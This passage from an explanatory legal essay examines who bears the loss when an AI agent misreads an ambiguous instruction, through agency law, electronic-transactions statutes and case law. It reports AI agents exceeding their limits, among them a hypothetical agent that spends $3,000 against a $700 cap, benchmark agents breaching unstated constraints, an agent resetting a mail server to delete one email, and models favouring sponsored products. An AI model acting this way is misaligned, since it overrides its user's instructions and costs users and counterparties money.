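# Who Bears the Loss When an AI Agent Misreads an Ambiguous Instruction

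## The parties, the instruction and three kinds of error

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person by acting outside the conversation, such as by booking rooms, buying goods, sending messages or deleting files. People usually direct it in a few words of ordinary language. When the agent misreads those words, someone is left with a loss, such as a room nobody wants or a bill nobody agreed to. American law has no single rule for who bears that loss. The answer comes from several bodies of rules developed for human representatives, ordinary contracts, payment cards and defective goods, and it depends first on who the parties are and what kind of error the agent made.

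### From instruction to action

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. A language model alone can draft an itinerary but cannot book it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that engineers add a planning method that breaks a large task into smaller ones, a memory from which the system retrieves what it needs, and tools. A tool connects the agent to other software, so it can run a search, open a company's records or pay with the user's credentials.

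The work then runs in a loop, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes. The model receives a conversation containing the application developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools, and it produces a message. If the message is addressed to a tool, the surrounding software runs that tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with a marker that ends the turn. A request for a hotel might take a dozen rounds, including one to open the calendar, several to search and one to pay.

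Inside the loop, a search and a payment take the same form, but the effects of a payment can be hard to undo. For this reason, Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, treat agents that commit money or make contracts as a separate class. They note that such agents can act without human review. The company that supplies the agent can add a confirmation step to the loop, where the agent must describe a planned act and get the user's approval before doing it. Without this step, the user may not learn of a booking until the receipt arrives.

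### What an instruction leaves out

No instruction states everything the person wants. The teaching site Open Casebook gives the example of a request to repair someone's brakes. The request authorizes using a half-inch socket and turning it the right way without mentioning either, but it doesn't authorize opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Whether it authorizes ordering the parts is less clear. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that law and computer science both knew this problem of under-specification before today's AI agents existed. Lawyers allow an agent to do whatever it reasonably understands the task to require, while computer scientists train the system to follow human preferences in the hope that it will fill the gaps acceptably.

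People sometimes leave gaps in an instruction deliberately. They may trust the agent's judgement more than their own, as Kolt notes, or may see that no list could cover every contingency. Asking about each gap also takes back some of the time that delegation was supposed to save. OpenAI adds that too many requests for approval over trivial matters could lead users to approve everything automatically.

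So a model has to guess, and its maker has to decide how. OpenAI instructs its models to assume that a user has roughly the goals and preferences of an "average, reasonable human being", and to avoid asking trivial questions. They should be more cautious where a misunderstanding could do irreversible harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to book flights, a hotel and ground transport for a business trip to London, using a saved account. The assistant first restates the plan, including a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead. These rules are a target that OpenAI concedes its released models do not fully meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also accepts that a model rarely has full information about the user's situation, and that ambiguity does more harm as models act more on their own.

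When people reword a question, the changes show what they left out the first time. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who used an AI research agent, and selected the conversations in which the researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. The most common omission was a limit of scope, such as a time or place (45% of the 176), followed by a precise term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%). The sample is small and includes only questions that people chose to reword, so it is better evidence of what people leave out than of how often they do so.

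Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test questions and gave the original and edited versions to three agents. The agents most often answered with no sign that anything was missing. When an agent did acknowledge a gap, it usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. In three of the four test conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that did not mention the gap.

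*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that change things, such as setting file permissions. Each of the 48 tasks had seven versions. One was complete, and in each of the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses (the software that runs the loop around a model), made 20,160 runs. The completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear, partly because some agents stopped to ask. It fell by only 2.1 points when the constraints were unclear, but the share of runs that stayed within the intended constraints fell by 73 points.

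Agents tended to stall when the goal was unclear, but when a limit was unclear, they tended to finish the job and break the limit. The scoring counted breaches of restrictions that the instruction had never mentioned, so the 73 points do not measure disobedience. They do suggest that an unstated limit gives a user little protection, and a spending limit is easy to leave unstated. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the agents' own questions would have allowed them to complete much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations.

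### Who can bear the loss

Four parties may be involved when an agent gets an instruction wrong. The user is the person or firm that instructs the agent and for whom it acts. The provider is the company that builds and supplies the agent, whether on its own model or another firm's. The counterparty is the outside person or firm the agent deals with, such as a hotel or shop. A deployer is a business that uses an agent to deal with its own customers or suppliers. Riedl and Desai mention an airline whose chatbot authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed.

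One firm can hold two of these roles. A hotel that takes bookings through its own AI agent is a deployer, and it is also the counterparty to a guest whose agent books there. Two firms can also share the provider's role, as when a company sells a shopping app that runs on someone else's language model. The fault may then be hard to attribute to either business, since Huang and colleagues found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem", an old difficulty with computing technology in which designers, deployers and users each contribute to the harm.

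The agent itself is not on the list because it is software and not a legal entity, as Stern and Greenwood put it, so a court cannot hold it liable. It also owns nothing. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who tells a human agent to send a document by overnight mail for no more than $100, and the agent spends $150. If the overspending is beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50, but a software agent could not owe it.

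Kolt doubts that engineers could give the software its own money, or at least something to lose. A fine has no obvious effect on a system that does not value money, and a system built to value its own money would have interests that compete with the user's, a conflict that agency law tries to prevent. The $50 loss therefore stays with the user, moves to the provider, the deployer or the counterparty, or is shared among some of them. Card issuers and insurers can take over part of a loss under their own rules and contracts.

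### Principal, agent and third party

Lawyers used the word "agent" for people long before software engineers adopted it. In the simplest case, one person, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. A contract the agent then makes with a third party can bind the principal as if the principal had made it in person. The textbook writer Kleinberger (2011) describes the agent as the principal's "interface" with other people. The American Law Institute, a private body, summarizes the American judge-made rules in its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow although no legislature enacted it.

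Whether the principal is bound depends mainly on the agent's authority. Actual authority rests on what the principal said or did towards the agent, as the agent reasonably understands it. Apparent authority rests on a third party's reasonable belief that the agent has authority, where that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct.

In an example from Stern and Greenwood, a manager who runs a whiskey bar's menu may have actual authority to order supplies for alcohol-free cocktails in January even if the owner never mentioned them. Under the American Law Institute's definition, she has apparent authority only if the supplier's belief that she can buy for the bar is traceable to something the owner said or did, such as making her manager. Stern and Greenwood's example of apparent authority, in which the manager tells a supplier that she may buy on the bar's behalf, is therefore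 slightly incomplete, because her word alone is not enough.

An agent who acts outside actual authority breaches a duty to the principal, which is why the human agent in the overnight-mail example owes the $50. The principal may still accept the unauthorised act afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it makes the deal the principal's own.

In a dispute over an AI agent, the user roughly corresponds to the principal in agency law, and the counterparty to the third party. The AI itself is harder to place, because Kleinberger, among others, denies that a machine or program can be an agent in the legal sense.

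### One hotel booking, three errors

In an invented example, a user gives an AI agent access to a calendar and a stored payment card and writes, "Book me a hotel near the conference, three nights, around $200." The agent books and pays without asking the user to confirm. The seller, who is the counterparty, keeps the money, and the user does not think they should have to pay. No deployer is involved unless the seller also takes bookings through an AI agent.

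| Version | What the user meant or added | What the agent does | Amount in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasonable misreading | Meant $200 for the whole stay | Reads $200 a night and books a non-refundable room for $600 | $400 |
| 2. Careless misreading | Meant the city where the conference takes place, which the user's open calendar shows | Books a room for $600 in the wrong city | $600 |
| 3. Overreach | Added "never spend more than $700" | Buys a $3,000 conference package because it includes a room | $2,300 above the limit, or the full $3,000 |

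A reasonable misreading is an error in which the agent chooses a meaning that the words and context fairly allow but the user did not intend. Hotels commonly quote prices by the night, and $200 for all three nights would mean a room at about $67 a night. A human assistant could easily have made the same booking. So could a system that read the instruction as the average user would mean it, because this user meant something else. The user did get a room in the right place for the right nights, so the dispute is about $400 and not the whole price.

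In a careless misreading, information available to the agent showed that its reading was wrong or doubtful. The wording in version 2 is as open as in version 1, because "the conference" doesn't name a city, but the calendar shows which city is meant. A room in the wrong city is useless, so the whole $600 is at stake. Calling the error careless doesn't settle who, if anyone, was careless. The provider may have built an agent that skips the calendar, or the user may have left an old entry in it.

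Overreach is an act that no fair reading of the instruction covers, or that breaks an express limit. The $3,000 package costs more than four times the limit. It is also hard to describe as a hotel booking, although a program that searches for any purchase containing a room could arrive at it. Version 3 differs from the *AM-Bench* runs in which agents broke unstated restrictions, because here the instruction stated the limit.

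Engineers tend to sort errors by cause. OpenAI separates misunderstanding the task, as when a user asks for a tidier desktop and loses all the files on it, from mistakes in carrying out a task the model understood. Riedl and Desai call every case in which an agent exceeds its user's wishes an "errant tool problem", including that of a real shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. That label is too broad for deciding who pays. The purchase might be a reasonable misreading if the user had asked for eggs during a shortage and named no price, but it would be overreach if the user had asked only for a price comparison.

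## Whether software can be an agent in law

In version 3 of the hotel example, the user set a limit of $700 and the AI bought a conference package for $3,000. If the AI is an agent in the legal sense, the limit restricts its power to commit the user. If it is a tool, the purchase may count as the user's own act even though it exceeded the limit. American law treats AI as a tool by default, but scholars disagree about whether it should continue to do so.

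### Why an agent must be a person

The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, both of whom must agree to it. In law, a person is a human being or an organization, such as a company, that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software is neither, and it cannot agree to the relationship.

The requirement makes practical sense because the role of agent carries duties and liabilities. An agent is a fiduciary, meaning someone who must put another's interests before their own. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that a human agent who exceeds their authority may lose accrued pay, have to cover the expenses, and become personally liable to the third party for the deal. A program cannot bear these losses because it has no pay to lose and no money to honour a contract.

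The Institute concludes in its official comment, which Kolt quotes, that a program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It regards programs as, "at present", instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the Institute would treat the user like the user of any other faulty instrument. Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule as technology advances. The Institute also cited only one article in support and did not cite earlier scholarship that took the opposite view.

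The comment dates from 2006, the same year that Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the *Restatement*'s reporter, compared such software to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt replies that some systems can now withhold information from people and deceive them, so descriptions of a machine that merely follows its programming no longer fit. That is a good answer to the typewriter comparison, but it does not satisfy the personhood requirement, which also excludes a horse even though a horse chooses its own steps.

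Businesses have tried to use their software's apparent independence as a defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### How a program's act becomes the user's

If the AI is not an agent, the law needs another way to connect its purchases to someone. Lawyers use the term attribution for treating a system's act as the act of a particular person. The main US statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a standard text that state legislatures can enact. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

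Section 14 of UETA covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without human review, not agents in the *Restatement*'s sense. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the electronic agents of two parties may form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did or the terms they reached. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), an individual may also form a contract by dealing with a program, if they do something they are free to refuse to do and have reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the transaction.

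If the seller in version 3 takes bookings through an automated website, two electronic agents have dealt with each other. The user therefore cannot escape the purchase merely because no human looked at the package first.

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) provides only that a contract "may" be formed through electronic agents. Ordinary contract law decides whether one was formed and on what terms. According to an explanatory note in the Alaska Legislature's records, UETA's purpose is to remove barriers to electronic commerce, and it is not a general contracting statute. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the record's effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances. Neither section settles whether a purchase the user had forbidden is still the user's act.

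The federal E-SIGN Act (2000), which also applies in New York, has a similar gap. It prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not specify when an action is attributable, which is the question in dispute.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) answers it more directly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, wrote it as a template, so it has legal force only where a state enacts it. Article 7 has four parts:

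1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not, by itself, a reason to deny attribution.
4. Other law decides what consequences follow from attribution.

In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the second rule is meant to identify the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and how the parties or others in their trade usually do business. The person need not know about each of the system's operations, and a court need not determine what the person was thinking.

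On these factors, the $3,000 package in version 3 is most likely attributable to the user, who started the task, supplied the card and needed a room. The provider has more control over how the software works, which favors attributing the package to the provider instead. But UNCITRAL wrote the rule with services run by outside companies in mind, and running such a service does not by itself make the provider the person who uses the system.

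The user could argue that they used the system to book a room, not to buy conference packages. This argument is weak under the Model Law because, under the third rule, an unexpected outcome is not a sufficient reason on its own, and the $700 limit does not give anyone else a stronger link to the purchase. The argument is stronger under UETA and E-SIGN, which contain no such rule.

Attribution under Article 7 is not the same as liability. UNCITRAL leaves complaints about unexpected outcomes to other rules, such as the law of mistake and an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. It also preserves any claim the user has against the provider. Still, it starts from the position that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system does.

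Agency law can also apply when a person uses an AI on someone else's behalf. If an office assistant uses an AI to book the boss's hotel, the assistant can be the boss's agent because the assistant is a person, and the AI is the assistant's tool. UNCITRAL expressly leaves agency law in place for such cases. The boss's $700 limit then restricts the assistant's authority as it would in any agency relationship, even though it was the software that exceeded the limit.

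### The dispute over agency law

Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under the common law today, though some scholars he cites think they should be. John Fischer argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent whenever a principal uses it in the same way. Matthew Scherer wrote in 2018 that agency law already provides for agents who use discretion and sometimes act directly against their instructions, which would make unpredictable software a familiar problem. Kolt suggests that agency could be a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying agency law to more autonomous systems.

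Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for finding problems and possible remedies, but does not apply it to AI directly. A human agent, for example, must interpret instructions reasonably and must sometimes ask what the principal meant. Kolt therefore proposes training AI systems to remain uncertain about their users' goals, which makes them more likely to ask.

Desai and Riedl take a similar approach but are firmer that AI agents "are tools". They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering that would do both. Much of it already exists in online commerce. In one of their examples, a user asks for the best phonograph under $500, and the AI finds one for $399 and asks for her approval before buying it. Her bank can also alert her to any transaction above $250. Desai and Riedl think such controls may restrain software more reliably than the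 threat of a lawsuit restrains a human agent.

That may be true where the controls are in place, but in version 3 the AI pays without a confirmation step, so a bank alert would reach the user only after the purchase. The approach is more useful for preventing the loss than for deciding who bears it.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents are not analogous to agents in law. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another may run it, and a third may add instructions and tools before the user types a request. The user cannot see or change most of this, and no single company fits the legal role of agent.

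They also argue that software cannot fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. On loyalty, they cite a test of 23 language models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. On care, they describe an AI agent that reset a mail server to delete one email, and they say that no profession has set a standard of competent conduct for such systems. On obedience, they cite several studies in which models missed more of the user's constraints as instructions became more complex. They add that the threat of liability would not deter the software.

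The evidence about duties is not enough to support Cheong and colleagues' conclusion. A dishonest or careless human agent is still an agent, and the contracts they were authorised to make still bind the principal. The duties are also owed between agent and principal, whereas the $700 limit matters because it affects a third party. The arguments from divided control and missing consent are stronger because they concern whether an agency relationship exists at all.

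Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also rely on consent. They note that many scholars would instead treat an AI failure as a product defect, for which the provider would pay. Users may be poorly placed to spot defects and unable to fix those they find. Providers cannot foresee every use of their software and may resist a risk they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian therefore want users and providers to divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default.

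Other scholars see no need for agency law here. Kolt quotes Shawn Bayern, who wrote in 2021 that agency law "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms" and adds ambiguities. Simon Chesterman's objection, also from 2021, bears most directly on version 3. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If that rule covered software, the user would escape responsibility just when the system was furthest out of control, and the software could not pay in the user's place.

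### What happens to the $700 limit

Suppose first that a court treats the AI as an agent. No reasonable agent could read "never spend more than $700" as permission to spend $3,000, so the AI had no actual authority to buy the package. The user owes nothing unless they ratify the purchase or the seller can show apparent authority, which depends on the user's own words or conduct. Without either, the seller has to return the $3,000 and may be left with a room it could have sold to someone else. The seller could sue a human agent for that loss, but it can't sue a program and has nobody to sue in its place.

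If the AI is a tool, the limit no longer has this effect. The user gave an instruction to a machine, the machine failed to follow it, and the user's card was charged for the package. Between the user and the seller, the purchase is presumed to be the user's. The user is therefore $3,000 worse off unless a rule of contract law undoes the purchase or the user can recover the money from the provider.

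A third possibility is that the provider is the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, considers several ways of assigning the roles. When a traveller asks an airline's own AI to book a flight, the traveller is at best a third party. When a program updates a user's blog under the user's name, there is no agency relationship. But when an imaginary literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's book to publishers, the agency itself may be the author's agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that this is the only plausible way to assign the role of agent, and that the company would then have to take full responsibility for what its AI does.

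A company satisfies the personhood requirement, so a software provider could be an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a hiring case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California considered a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The court let the claim proceed but did not decide whether it was true. The ruling doesn't imply that the provider of a booking app agrees to act as each user's agent, and the service terms may deny it.

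| View of the AI | Effect of the $700 limit | Who starts with the loss in version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is the user's agent | The purchase does not bind the user unless there was apparent authority or ratification | The seller, with no solvent agent to pursue |
| The AI is the user's tool | The limit does not by itself stop the purchase from being the user's act | The user, who may have a claim against the provider or a defence in contract law |
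| The provider is the user's agent | The purchase does not bind the user unless there was apparent authority or ratification | The seller, who can pursue the provider |

A good reason for the tool view is that the seller could not see the limit. Blycha and colleagues explain that current technical systems can show that someone gave an AI agent access, but not what legal authority it had or who answers for it. In version 3, the seller's website received a working card and a properly completed order. Desai and Riedl write that if principals could keep the good deals their agents made and disown the bad ones, third parties could never rely on an agent, and people would lose most of the benefit of having one.

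The user also has a fair complaint. They stated a spending limit in plain words, which was the one thing an ordinary person could do to control the risk. A human assistant given the same instruction would have had no actual authority to spend more. Under the tool view, the user loses that protection by giving the job to software, even though the software takes instructions in the same language and makes many of the same choices.

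A court could give the limit some weight without treating the AI as a person. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine what a party intended when a machine acted for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the party used it. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges, but an express limit of $700 would be strong evidence of what the user intended. The user would still need a rule that makes their intention count against a seller who did not know of it.

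Whether the AI is a tool or an agent matters much less in version 1, where the user meant $200 for the whole stay and the AI booked three nights for $600. Under the tool view, that booking is the user's act. Agency law would probably reach the same result, because an agent has authority to do what it reasonably takes the instruction to mean.

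## When a wrong but reasonable reading still counts as authorised

A human assistant who booked the $600 room in version 1 would have misunderstood the user but probably acted with authority. Because actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable understanding, a deal the principal never had in mind can still bind them. Judges developed this rule for people, who form an understanding of what they are told. A court applying it to an AI agent must first decide whose understanding to examine.

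### What the agent may take the words to mean

The current American rule is section 2.02 of the *Restatement*, which Open Casebook reproduces. An agent has actual authority to take any action "designated or implied in the principal's manifestations". A manifestation is something the principal says or does that shows what they want. In version 1, the manifestations are the message and the access to the calendar and card. The user's idea of spending $200 on the whole stay is not one of them, because the user never conveyed it.

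The agent must interpret the principal's words and conduct reasonably. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning controls. For example, if an assistant has learned over several trips that the boss always gives hotel budgets as totals, a $200 budget doesn't authorise a room at $200 a night, even though hotels quote prices by the night. If the agent knows of no special meaning, the words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them to mean in context.

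That context includes every circumstance of which the agent has notice, which under the *Restatement* means facts the agent has reason to know as well as facts the agent does know. It also includes the agent's fiduciary duty, so an assistant who earns commission can't choose the more expensive of two plausible meanings for the sake of a larger payment.

The agent also needs a reasonable view of the principal's objectives, based on the instruction and the circumstances in which it was given. In version 2, the objective is to stay near a particular conference. A room in another city doesn't serve that objective, even if it is next door to a different conference.

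A court judges whether a reading was reasonable as of the moment the agent decides how to act, so what the principal explains afterwards doesn't count against the agent. An AI agent makes many of these decisions in one task, because each round of its loop can add information. Choosing the wrong city might be reasonable in the first round but unreasonable by the time of payment if the agent has opened the calendar in between.

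An agent also has implied authority to do what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook gives the example of an agent driving a package across the country, who may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. But in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney had no authority to sign a hospital admission form's arbitration agreement, which gives up the right to go to court.

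An agent that books a hotel therefore has implied authority to give the guest's name and accept ordinary booking terms. Its authority to accept the non-refundable rate in version 1 is less certain, since the user didn't mention one. Accepting that rate was probably incidental to the booking if most rooms near the conference came on those terms, but it is harder to defend if a refundable room cost only a few dollars more.

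### Who paid for muddled instructions

In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Justice Bouck, 1935), the Colorado Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the American rule to a mix-up over property taxes. A Wyoming lender used a Colorado company, managed by B. T. Smith, to find borrowers. One applicant, May Ball, wanted to borrow $3,000 against her property. Her form listed $525.61 in unpaid taxes and, separately, balances of $345.84 for paving and $90.86 for a storm sewer, which she was paying the city in instalments.

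In March 1931 the lender approved the loan on condition that Ball pay about $500 in "City improvement taxes" and the last half of her 1930 general tax. The $500 figure didn't match anything on the form. Smith wrote back that he would take care of all unpaid taxes, including the assessments falling due during 1931. He had already told the lender's Denver agent much the same. The lender corrected neither statement. In September it sent a check for $551.60 and wrote that this should pay the improvement taxes "in full" and also clear $114.90 in delinquent taxes.

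Smith spent $421.72 to clear the delinquent taxes, including those of the following years, and $136.24 on one instalment each for the paving and the sewer. The later instalments stayed unpaid. When the borrowers defaulted and proved insolvent, the lender sued Smith and his company for $427.62, claiming that he had not applied the money as instructed. The trial judge directed the jury to find for the lender.

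The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that if an instruction reasonably allows two meanings and the agent adopts one, the principal must bear any loss that results from having meant the other. Smith's reading was reasonable. The lender's letters were inconsistent, and $551.60 could not have paid for everything the lender later claimed to have wanted. Paying instalments early would also have been unusual in Colorado, and Smith had told the lender how he understood the job months before he spent the money.

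According to an early US federal decision, Case No. 7,822 in *The Federal Cases*, an agent with discretion must use their best judgement, and an agent with a positive order must obey it or refuse to act. But a court must read ambiguous orders "most strongly against him who gave them".

The leading English authority is *Ireland v Livingston*, decided in 1872 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, ordered 500 tons of sugar from George Ireland's firm of commission agents in Mauritius. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents sent just under 400 tons, and Livingston refused to take it. The parties disputed whether his order allowed a shipment that small.

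The House of Lords decided for the agents. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that when an order has two possible meanings and the agent adopts one in good faith, the principal can't disown the act by claiming to have meant the other. The manual *Secretarial practice* repeats the rule for people who act under a power of attorney, a document authorising one person to act for another. It adds that they should keep to their chosen interpretation "consistently". That could be difficult for an AI agent, since a language model may interpret the same sentence differently on different runs.

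Smith and Ireland were agents in dispute with their own principals. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, decided in Ceylon in 1921, an outside seller relied on the same rule to enforce a contract. Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, had a young representative in India named Gordon Bonas. In April 1916 Weiss cabled Bonas about an offer of coconut oil from a Colombo trader who did business as Alim: "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew."

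Weiss meant for Bonas to get the offer renewed so that Weiss could look for a buyer in London. Bonas took the instruction to mean that he should accept the offer if Alim renewed it, and he bought 150 tons at £57 10s a ton. Weiss refused to confirm the purchase because there were no buyers.

Chief Justice Bertram held that the contract bound Weiss. He accepted that the cable, read strictly, did not direct Bonas to buy, but reasoned that cables are "necessarily curt and leave something to be supplied". Bonas's reading was reasonable, and both he and the seller could rely on it. Bertram conceded that this extended the rule beyond the earlier cases, where the words themselves had two meanings. He also relied on other grounds, including that Weiss had presented Bonas as his representative and had later taken delivery of some of the oil. The case therefore supports the rule only moderately, but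 its facts are close to those of a short message to an AI agent.

The High Court of Australia's *International Paper Company v. Spicer* (1906) gives a reason for extending the rule to outsiders. A New York paper manufacturer had appointed agents in Sydney under a document requiring that all contracts "be submitted for approval". This could mean that the agents were allowed only to pass on offers, or that they were allowed to make contracts which stood unless the manufacturer objected. Chief Justice Griffith thought that if an agent could rely on a reasonable reading of such words, a customer who had dealt with the agent had an even stronger claim to do so. The court allowed a new trial and did not finally decide whether the manufacturer owed anything.

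These decisions concern ambiguity in what the principal told the agent. A seller who relies on an ambiguous statement that the principal made directly to them may do worse. In *Woodhouse AC Israel Cocoa Ltd SA v Nigerian Produce Marketing Co Ltd* (1972), the House of Lords considered estoppel, a rule that can hold people to statements others have relied on. Lord Hailsham required the statement to be clear and unequivocal, even if the other side had misread it and acted on it. In version 1, the seller's better argument is that the agent had actual authority, because the user never told the seller anything about the price.

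### When the agent should have asked

Lord Leggatt (2023) explained in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* that an agent does not breach the contract with the principal by acting on an honest and reasonable understanding of an instruction. But it must also be reasonable for the agent to rely on that understanding without checking it.

Lord Leggatt took the point from the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit (a bank's undertaking to pay a seller) for a shipment of cloves. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that agents can normally expect to act on their instructions without further inquiry. But if the ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", it "may well be ..." for the agent to have it clarified first, if time permits. He added that modern communications made this easier. His wording is tentative and does not set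 out a general duty to query every instruction.

In a 1926 case that Lord Leggatt also discusses, two courts disagreed about the same message. A customer named Hilton telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought that, given the mismatch, the bank should have asked him what he meant. The House of Lords did not doubt that the bank had a duty of care, but found no breach.

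No such duty arises when the instruction is clear, because there is nothing to interpret. In *Philipp*, fraudsters tricked a customer into ordering payments of £700,000. The Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question her orders, because she had unequivocally authorised them.

Section 2.02's test leads to a similar result, though the section does not mention asking for clarification. A reasonable person who sees two likely meanings and can easily reach the principal will often ask before spending the principal's money. Bonas asked what Weiss's cable meant, but he asked the seller, who had an interest in the answer. A stricter court might have held that against him.

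An AI agent can ask its user a question in seconds, so it has less excuse for guessing than Ireland's firm, whose letters took weeks to reach Liverpool. But a user in a meeting might not see the question for three hours, and the last room near the conference could sell in that time. Some users also tell an agent to finish a task without interrupting them, which is itself an instruction about how to deal with gaps.

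The law should excuse an agent's guess when a reasonable reader would not have noticed a second meaning, or when waiting for an answer would have defeated the task. If it never excused a guess, agents would have to ask about every gap and would be of little use. Weighing the burden of asking against the expected loss is a matter for negligence law.

In version 2 of the hotel booking, "the conference" plainly does not name a city, so the agent has to find the city in the context or ask. The ambiguity in version 1 is harder to notice, because "three nights, around $200" looks complete to someone used to hotel prices, who could easily miss that $200 might be the total for the stay. But if the search showed several hotels near the conference with rooms at $65 a night, both readings would be plausible, and a reasonable agent would ask before making a non-refundable payment of about $600.

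Smith's letters suggest an easier way to get the same protection. He stated his understanding and gave the lender time to correct it. An AI agent could do this by writing, "I'll book three nights at $200 a night, $600 in total," and waiting for a reply. The agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually stated their assumptions but didn't wait. If the user first learns of an assumption from the receipt, their earlier silence doesn't show that they agreed to it.

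### Whose understanding counts

Lord Leggatt's version of the rule requires an honest and reasonable understanding. Honesty is hard to apply to software, which has no beliefs that the law recognises. Reasonableness is easier to apply, because a court can compare what the software did with an outside standard, and there are at least three it could choose. A court could also treat a preference saved in the software's memory, such as "my hotel budgets are totals", as knowledge of what the user means.

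Under a reasonable human agent standard, the court would decide how a competent human assistant with the same message, calendar and card would have understood the job. This fits how people use AI agents, since they write in ordinary language and expect the agent to take it in the ordinary way. It also means a provider can't lower the standard by building a poor system.

The main difficulty is deciding what the agent should be treated as knowing. An AI agent may be able to search ten years of email in moments, which no human assistant would read before booking a room. Treating the agent as knowing everything it could open would make almost any misreading look careless in hindsight, but counting only what it did open would favour an agent that ignores the calendar over one that reads it. A sensible middle course is to count what a reasonable person doing the task would have checked, which includes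 the calendar entry for the trip but not a remark in a three-year-old email.

Under a **reasonably built system** standard, the court would compare the agent with competently designed systems of the same kind. This allows for the differences between software and people, and tests such as *AM-Bench* could provide evidence. But if the court relied on how systems usually perform, any weakness they all shared would count as reasonable, such as breaking limits that the instruction left unclear. The court could not use a professional standard instead, because none exists yet.

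This standard also raises a practical problem, because whether the user and the seller have a contract could depend on engineering choices that neither of them can see. Expert evidence about those choices may be worth paying for in a lawsuit against the provider, but rarely in a dispute over a $600 room.

**What the provider knew about the system's behaviour.** A provider's employees may know from complaints or testing that users who write "three nights, around $200" often mean the total, or that the agent tends to skip the calendar. Of the three, this is the closest to the first step of section 2.02, which looks for a meaning the agent actually knows.

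The match is still weak, because nobody at the provider read this user's message, and knowing what many users mean is not the same as knowing what this one meant. The standard would also reward companies for not studying their agents' errors, since a court would then find no knowledge. And it would make a seller's contract depend on the internal records of a company the seller may never have dealt with.

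The human standard is therefore the best test of whether the agent had actual authority to make a booking. The system's quality and the provider's knowledge of its faults matter more to whether the provider should pay for the result.

### The two bookings under each standard

| Standard | Version 1: $200 a night | Version 2: the wrong city |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable human agent | Authorised, unless the search showed suitable rooms at about $67 a night | Not authorised, because an assistant with the calendar would have checked it or asked |
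| Reasonably built system | Authorised, if competent systems would treat such a budget as nightly | Not authorised, if competent systems would check a connected calendar |
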